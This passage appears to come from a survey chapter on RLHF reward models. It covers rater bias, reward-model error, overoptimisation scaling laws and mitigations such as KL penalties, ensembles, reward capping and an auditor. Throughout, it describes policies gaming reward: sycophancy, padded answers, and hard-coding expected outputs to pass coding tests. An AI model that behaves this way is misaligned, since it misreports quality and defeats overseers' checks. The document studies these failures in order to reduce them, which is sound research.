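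The researchers then instructed the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, without showing raters the instructions, and checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. These tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

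Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, perhaps because a poor first impression affected their other judgements.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this could partly be because good answers sound more assertive. There is preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. However, the two models also differ in many other ways.

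The missed errors come from bias in the raters, so even a reward model that predicted these crowdworkers' judgments perfectly would reward confident mistakes too highly.

### Altering one feature at a time

In ordinary comparisons, a longer answer may also be more complete, and an assertive one better informed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by changing one at a time. They had GPT-4o make answers longer, more structured, fuller of jargon, more agreeable to the user or vaguer. Since rewriting can change other things by accident, GPT-4o then rewrote each result to remove the added feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Four open reward models scored 100 such pairs for each feature. Three crowdworkers also judged each pair, except for vagueness, where the questions were technical and three of the researchers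 judged the answers themselves.

The reward models gave the longer version the higher score in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of people chose it in only 33.7%. They scored the vaguer version higher about 61% of the time, and their ranking differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. The reward models were close to neutral on jargon, scoring the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, but people chose that version in only 20.9%. The human percentages for length and jargon are each based on about 90 pairs, so they could be off by around ten points, but the gaps between the models and people are wider than that.

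These gaps look like model error, and the training data suggest how the one for jargon arose. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Jargon may have come with real expertise in those pairs, whereas the rewritten pairs added jargon without the expertise. But the people in the experiment didn't provide the training labels, so some of the gap could be a difference in taste between them and the people who did.

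The result was different for lists. The reward models favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often, so the models did not overestimate people's preference for lists. The experiment did not measure whether lists help people understand the answer or merely make it look organised, so it cannot show whether that preference is a rater bias.

The reward models favoured the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen by coin toss. The models and the people favoured agreement at similar rates but often in different answers, so comparing only the averages would miss much of the models' error.

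### Unintended features and the influence of the base model

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared an open reward model before and after training on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer in the dataset for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities the comparisons were supposed to reward. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, could influence the score unintentionally. A regression estimated how much each feature added to the score with the others held constant.

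Training mostly had the intended effect. Before training, a harmless answer scored 0.85 lower than a harmful one with otherwise the same features, and afterwards it scored 2.09 higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

The trained reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. Some of those pairs probably have poor labels. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of all pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the raters in only 34% of pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both before and after training, compared with 86% where the reward model agreed with them both times. The 26% miss rate is also close to the 27% rate at which two InstructGPT raters disagreed with each other, so the misses can't all count as model error.

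To test the influence of style, Revel and colleagues had another language model reword 1% of the answer pairs while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only positive sentiment had a significant effect. When rewording made the chosen answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected one rose by about 13%. This is a small error by the reward model if raters would have kept their original choices, but the researchers did not ask them to judge the reworded answers.

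Some of a reward model's leanings may come from its underlying language model, which learned to associate certain words and ideas during pretraining, before any comparisons. The comparisons correct only the associations they happen to test. If the base model associates good advice with personal independence, for example, and few comparisons concern family duty, the reward model may favour answers that urge independence even though no rater chose them. This inherited value bias would be model error wherever raters would have chosen differently.

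GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model often disagreed with raters about the same pairs. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models, though trained separately, may have inherited similar representations of helpfulness and harmlessness from pretraining. They could not test this without access to the pretraining data, and poor labels would explain the pattern just as well. A cleaner test would be to train reward models from different base models on the same comparisons, because any consistent difference between them could not come from the raters.

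An unwanted feature can also dominate training. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed. They give only this one example, with no rates or human judgements for comparison, so the source of the fault is unclear. Perhaps apologies often appeared in polite refusals that raters had good reason to prefer, and the reward model learned to reward the apologies instead. Or raters may simply have liked an apologetic tone.

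### Why predictive accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. A shortcut such as rewarding length will often pass this test, because longer answers tend to be more complete in the held-out pairs too. In the worked example, the reward model that gives credit for length and the one that ignores it both predict 68% of choices. The difference matters once a policy starts writing longer answers that are no more complete.

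Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, which determines how far training shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring answer. If a rare kind of answer gets far too much reward, accuracy barely falls, but strong optimisation may lead the policy to write that kind of answer most of the time.

In 2023 Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra called this problem objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to predict people's choices and the policy to maximise the reward model's scores, but they judge the finished assistant on something else, such as how useful it is. Because these goals differ, success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next.

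Singhal and colleagues changed the reward model's training data in several ways and compared each resulting policy with the one from standard RLHF, again using language models as judges. For "balanced", they removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. For "mismatched answers added", they added comparisons in which an answer to the prompt beat an answer to a different prompt. For "uncertain pairs only", they kept only the comparisons on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

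| Dataset and change | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Policy's win rate against standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, standard | 70% | 0.55 | 50% |
| Stack, balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 57% |
| Stack, mismatched answers added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 58% |
| RLCD, standard | 80% | 0.67 | 50% |
| RLCD, mismatched answers added | 80% | 0.43 | 44% |
| RLCD, uncertain pairs only | 77.2% | 0.57 | 50% |

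On Stack, balancing the data lowered the reward model's accuracy by eight points but produced a better policy, whose answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. On RLCD, adding mismatched answers left accuracy unchanged and made the policy worse. A lower correlation between reward and length didn't reliably predict a better policy either. Reward models need some accuracy, since a policy can't learn anything useful from random scores, but in this range accuracy is little help in choosing between them.

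Public benchmarks can also miss these biases. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on comparisons in which answers with an added fault always lost. The models then favoured jargon 25.8 points less often and vagueness 29.8 points less often, but their average RewardBench scores hardly changed. RewardBench 2, the benchmark's successor, is harder because most of its tasks ask for the best of four answers, but it still counts correct picks rather than measuring what a policy could exploit.

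## What happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

An accurate reward model can still make a poor training target. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in monetary policy in 1975. Exam results, for example, are a fair guide to how well a school teaches until its funding depends on them and it starts drilling pupils on past papers.

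Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2020 with summaries of Reddit posts. They trained several policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation grew stronger, raters' approval fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

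Optimising ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, gave a similar result, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a model trained by imitation, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from a model trained on human feedback.

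### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring quality at every level of optimisation pressure would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human raters. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true measure of quality.

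The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold reward was always labelled the winner. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept a tenth for testing. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the winners. A smaller model's score is called the proxy reward. The researchers optimised policies against it, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and measured how the gold reward changed. They varied the size of the proxy model, the number of comparisons, the size of the policy and the KL penalty, which they set to zero in most PPO runs.

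On average, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, the proxy model scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it scored a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris highest, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though, and the gold reward for this one recovered with more samples.

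### Two laws for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the gold reward for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's gold reward to zero. Then

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α reflects the initial gain, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Their values depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples.

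With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here only for illustration, the best-of-n law gives:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. Beyond the peak, the gain falls slowly as n increases, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Drawing 1,000 samples instead of 147 loses only 5% of the gain. The researchers settled on this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

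For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that value of d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats and returns to zero after 55. The formula implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, so it probably fails for small changes to the policy.

PPO moves the policy much further from the base policy than best-of-n sampling does for the same gain, so distances in nats are not directly comparable between the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

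### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxy models gave higher gold rewards and could be optimised further before the gold reward began to fall. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same at every size and β fell as the proxy model grew. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and move it from 7.4 to 20 nats.

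More comparisons helped too, but the coefficients followed no clear law. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also about the same, even though a more capable policy could plausibly find the flaws in a reward model sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from only two policy sizes.

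### Why selection favours errors

The student with the best mark in an exam is probably good at the subject, but probably also had some luck with the questions. Similarly, the response with the highest reward is probably good, but its score is probably also too high. Suppose each response's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This reward model has no overall bias, since it overrates responses as often as it underrates them. But the best-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of 3.55, with 1.77 from quality and 1.77 from error. With a perfect reward model, the chosen response would have an average quality of 2.51.

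The share of a high score that comes from quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error),

which is one half here. Gao and colleagues prove this formula for normally distributed errors and point out that such errors cannot explain their curves. They make optimisation less effective, but quality still rises with the score.

For quality to fall, the errors have to be concentrated in responses that are actually bad. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is of a kind that the reward model badly misjudges, with a quality of −2 and a score of 10. The last column of the table adds these responses to the mix:

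| n | Winner's average score | Part due to quality | Part due to error | Winner's average quality with misjudged responses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

At n = 100, the misjudged responses do little harm because fewer than one batch in ten contains any. At n = 10,000, nearly every batch contains at least one, and the reward model always picks one. But they appear in only about 0.2% of random pairs, so they would barely affect the reward model's measured accuracy.

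Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to errors of this second kind, which appear once optimisation moves the policy away from the responses in the training comparisons. Length can cause such errors. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

### Errors with heavy tails

How bad the result can get depends partly on how common extreme errors are. They are extremely rare in a normal distribution, but a heavy-tailed distribution occasionally produces enormous values, as happens with financial returns. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential function as the threshold rises.

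*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the rewards of the base policy's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If quality is light-tailed, a policy that close to the base policy can be only slightly better, so reward can rise without limit while the gain in quality approaches zero.

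Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy but occasionally writes a response with an enormous reward. To see how little this costs, take a base policy whose chance of exceeding a reward of t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. Each policy below raises the average reward by about 15:

| Reward of the rare responses | How often the policy writes one | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10% | 1.06 |
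| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| Above 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Above 1 million | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

If rewards followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the same increase would require at least 150 nats.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely produce other policies. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

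The researchers examined two open reward models, of 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings that it would score unusually highly. If 1% of a chat model's outputs were the best string they found, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence from the original model would rise by more than 13 nats. This suggests that the reward model's errors are light-tailed, though no search can cover all possible texts.

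But if errors are usually light-tailed, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw is puzzling. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the quality of the response. They describe a reward model that scores very good and very bad responses correctly but overrates some middling responses and underrates others, so that its errors average out to zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to overrated middling responses, and raising the required score further does not produce excellent ones.

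### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. For each they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint, and they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

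For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse. IPO overoptimised less than the other two. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d did too, so the experiment doesn't confirm the formula's logarithmic term.

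Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. The DPO loss depends only on how training changes the odds between the two responses in each pair. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, of which raters have compared only A and B, with one rater choosing each. If the base policy writes A and B equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also writes them equally often. A policy that writes each half the time meets this condition, but so does one that writes each 1% of the time and writes C, which nobody has judged, the other 98%. They confirmed in a small artificial task that all three methods can shift probability towards sequences that were not in the data.

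Larger models overoptimised less, and the 1-billion-parameter model began to get worse almost immediately. This is consistent with the weak effect of policy size in the earlier experiment. In DPO a single network is both the policy and the reward model, so making it larger improves both. Gao and colleagues enlarged them separately and found that the size of the reward model mattered more.

### Newer experiments with larger models

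Two studies from 2026 repeat this kind of experiment with much larger gold models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they picked the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. This peak grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

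Their theory explains why the growth is slow. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected quality of the best of 2M responses is at most σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Under a pure √log M law, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only 41%. The theory also limits the gain to σ√(2K) for a policy K nats from the base policy, so a larger K is worthwhile only if there is enough data.

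The formula fitted far better than growth proportional to M or √M, though for the smallest proxy model, growth with log M fitted about equally well. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels. They selected among existing responses or reweighted them rather than training a policy. They leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

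In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters. It learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with them on 79% of held-out pairs. The proxy judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first.

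On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the non-reasoning judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with reasoning judges had lower peak ratings from the gold judge. Training raised the accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60% to 83%. The policy trained with this improved judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At that point, a policy trained with the original version of the judge was rated 542, though its peak had been lower than 803.

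Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. A smaller check with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Larger verdict-only judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy, so the benefit of a larger reward model appears to hold for newer models. For models that process images as well as text, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that greater model size reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards, but the 32-billion-parameter model still had an exploitation rate of 11.9% under the best conditions.

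### The error that a gold reward model hides

The exact curves may not carry over to current assistants. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both the gold and the proxy rewards, so the two may share flaws that the experiment could not detect. They also warn that their laws may fail for models that, unlike theirs, are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

A more basic limit, which the paper calls the main one, is that the experiment measures only model error, because the gold reward replaces the raters' choices. The gold model learned from InstructGPT's raters, and any bias it picked up from them counts as quality. In the riddle about holes and water, it gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48 and an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles 0.55.

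Experiments with human judges, like that of Stiennon and colleagues, have the same gap. To see what this can hide, add rater bias to the earlier calculation. The score is now quality plus rater bias plus model error, each independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the system picks the best of 100 responses:

| Reward model | Gain according to raters | Gain in quality | Gain in rater bias |
|---|---|---|---|
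| With model error | 2.90 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Without model error | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Half of the gain that raters report comes from their own bias. Removing all of the reward model's error improves quality, but it increases the effect of the bias by the same amount. If raters themselves overrate some rare kind of bad answer, as the reward model did in the earlier example, strong optimisation will produce such answers, and quality will collapse while raters report steady improvement.

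## Ways to limit overoptimisation and what they achieve

Developers have two broad ways to stop a reward model's errors from dominating training. They can keep the policy close to the kinds of response the reward model scores reliably, or make its scores reliable for more kinds of response.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

The simplest defence is to optimise less, for example by ending training early. In the earlier illustration of the law for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaked at 1.36 after 7.4 nats. Stopping at 3 nats would give 1.26 and stopping at 20 would give 1.12, so even a rough guess keeps most of the gain. But the peak's position depends on the reward model, and a developer can't find it from the proxy reward, which keeps rising after the peak. The developer has to ask people to rate the policy's responses at several stages of training.

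A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the base policy throughout training. In principle, it could do more than early stopping by producing better responses at the same distance from the base policy. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given distance, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty made training settle sooner and, as expected from the objective, raised the proxy reward at each distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

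PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the drift from the base policy, and it seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did. Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can also prevent much of the improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation when training against a single reward model, and this noticeably lowered the final gold reward. They got better results by using several reward models at once.

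### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If they learned slightly different things from the comparisons, a response that exploits an error in one of them may not score highly with the others. There are three common ways to combine the scores:

mean score = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

worst-case score = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalised score = mean − λ × variance.

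The variance measures how much the models disagree, and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. The table applies each rule to four invented answers, with three models and λ = 0.5. The last column gives the score that would match raters' choices.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, sound | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
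| Poor, overrated by one model | 0.6, 6.0, 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | −0.84 | 0.6 |
| Good but unusual, underrated by one model | 3.4, 3.6, 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.79 | 3.5 |
| Padded, overrated by all three | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 | 1.0 |

The mean ranks the poor answer above the sound one because a single model scores the poor answer far too high. The other two rules correct this, but they also rank the good, unusual answer below the ordinary one. All three rules rank the padded answer first.

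Coste and colleagues used much the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons, which differed only in the starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. In one condition, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree.

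In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses and reward models of 44 million parameters, optimising for the worst-case or variance-penalised score led to no overoptimisation, with or without flipped labels. Optimising for the mean score led to overoptimisation when labels were flipped. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. In PPO training, the worst-case and variance-penalised scores reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single model had needed. This small penalty barely reduced final quality.

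The researchers also tracked how much the reward models disagreed during PPO training with noisy labels. When the policy maximised their mean score, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5 times, so training was moving towards responses that some models overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

Flipping labels at random adds noise to the data without favouring any kind of answer. Real raters can make the same kind of error, such as missing mistakes in confident answers, and this experiment did not test how ensembles perform when they do.

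*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They reduced overoptimisation here too, but some faults survived because every reward model made similar errors, as with the padded answer in the table. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they did not remove these faults either.

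Coste and colleagues used the second, weaker kind of ensemble. They point out that fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger reward model. Their results can still be consistent with those of Eisenstein and colleagues, since the average gold reward can keep rising while some responses exploit a shared error.

Every member of an ensemble has to score every response. Developers can avoid this by averaging the weights of several reward models into one. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model of its own, reports that weight averaging in earlier work gave more reliable scores for responses unlike those in the training data. If the models differ only in a linear final layer, the averaged model gives exactly the mean of their scores, so it would also prefer the poor answer in the table to the sound one. If the models differ throughout,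 its score no longer equals that mean, but averaging still has no obvious way to remove an error that all the models share.

### Fresh comparisons

A reward model trained only once has to score increasingly unfamiliar responses as the policy changes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reward model agreed with a gold model about the current policy's responses. As standard training moved the policy away from its starting point, agreement fell towards 50%, the level expected by chance.

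Asking raters to compare the current policy's responses addresses this. In the earlier best-of-n example, badly misjudged responses appeared in only about 0.2% of random pairs. Once optimisation makes them the usual output, nearly every new comparison includes one, and raters can mark it down. This is why Christiano and colleagues wanted people to keep giving feedback during training. But each round of feedback takes time and money, and the policy may already be exploiting a different error when the next round begins.

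Coste and colleagues collected all their labels in advance and left open whether ensembles would still help if developers regularly retrained the reward models on new human comparisons. Ono and colleagues mention a cheaper alternative from 2025, which reweights the old comparisons to match what the current policy tends to write instead of collecting new labels. It cannot provide information about kinds of responses that the old comparisons never included.

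### Capping and reshaping the reward

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and change how training uses its score. One option is to cap the score, so that anything above the cap gets no extra reward. In the earlier example, the best of 10,000 responses had an average quality of −2, because the system always chose a badly misjudged response with a score of 10. If the developer capped all scores at 3 and broke ties at random, the system would choose a misjudged response only 6% of the time, and average quality would be about 1.5. This is still well below the 2.7 it would reach with no misjudged responses.

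The cap works here because far more good responses than bad ones reach it. That can change after training has exploited the reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined responses that scored above 0.85, which a cap would treat alike. Exploits, which score highly because of errors in the reward model, outnumbered genuine answers by 74 to 32 in a test of sycophancy, by 109 to 10 in a test of length, and by 303 to 2 in coding.

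Their own method tries to tell genuine responses from exploits. They train a policy, the hacker, which is rewarded for high scores and for escaping detection. Alongside it they train the auditor, a small network that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that a response is genuine. The auditor's examples of genuine responses are the raters' preferred answers, and its examples of exploits are hacker responses that score above the preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in an unusual way.

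The researchers then train the real policy with

adjusted reward = reward × (auditor's probability)^γ.

In one test, the auditor assigned an average probability of 0.89 to genuine responses and 0.21 to exploits. With γ = 2, a response assigned 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one assigned 0.21 keeps 4%.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible coding tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected output.

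| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Answer length (tokens) | Gaming in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble, mean score | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

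The KL penalty and the ensemble both reduced the exploits, but they also lowered helpfulness by 9 to 12 points. The auditor preserved nearly all of the helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's responses worked less well than the auditor, perhaps because it was done only once. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ensembles, since averaging is the least cautious way to combine scores.

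Two other 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results. GPT-4 classified programs as gaming or not, so those figures depend on its classifications. Beigi and colleagues also checked the auditor's genuine examples against independent measures for each task, so some of the improvement may come from information missing from the raters' choices.

The auditor partly generalised to tasks it wasn't trained on. An auditor trained only on length reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, and one trained only on code reduced it to 54.8%. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, which an outside developer may not have.

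*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group, describes a more selective cap. The researchers train a new reward model to distinguish a model's responses before RLHF from those after it, which gives an estimate of what RLHF rewarded. A second network breaks each score into contributions from separate features. If a feature contributes far more than usual to the scores of known exploits, developers can remove it from the reward, penalise it or limit the total contribution of all such features. The researchers report less exploitation, with capabilities within 3% of the original model's. But the method needs examples of each kind of exploit, so someone has to notice the problem first.

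### Discounting fragile scores

Ono and colleagues start from the way many current algorithms use rewards. The policy generates several responses to one prompt, and training makes a response more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If the reward model scores a bad response above the average, training makes that response more likely.

Their method calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move a response to the other side:

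Δ = distance of the score from the average / distance of the response's features from the average.

The features are the numbers that the final layer turns into a score. Training multiplies a response's influence by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the level of caution and Δ is the response's lead over the average score divided by its features' distance from the group's average. A response with more unusual features therefore needs a larger lead to keep the same influence. Suppose two responses both score 0.6 above average, but their features are 2 and 6 units from the group's average. Their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.1. With ε = 0.15, the first keeps half its influence, while the second gets a weight of −0.5, so training makes it less likely despite its high score.

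Ono and colleagues tested this on small open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, using summaries of Reddit posts and a set of general instructions. The table shows how often each policy's answer beat a reference answer. The baselines include two other recent methods. BSPO discourages responses that the reward model's training data do not support, and AdvPO trains against a pessimistic estimate of the reward.

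| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, summaries | Qwen 3B, summaries | Qwen 3B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 47.9% |
| Standard training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 42.3% |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 48.6% |
| Discounting fragile scores | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 50.8% |

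The new method helped Pythia 1B a lot, whose reward model was weak, but scored only 1.3 points higher than standard training for Qwen 3B on summaries. With Qwen 1.5B it did no better than standard training, and BSPO beat both. The ensemble left Pythia 1B worse than it had been before reinforcement learning, a much poorer result than Coste and colleagues found. The ensemble had three reward models instead of five, and they were smaller than the single reward model used elsewhere, but using larger ones did not help on this task.

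An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the smaller policies' answers and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the larger policies' answers, with no human judges. The researchers also used these two models to choose the settings for every method, so the win rates may be somewhat optimistic.

For Pythia 1B, the method finished with a higher gold reward than standard training would have reached with early stopping at its peak, around 100 nats. But when the researchers cut the KL penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the method.

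### A sparser reward model

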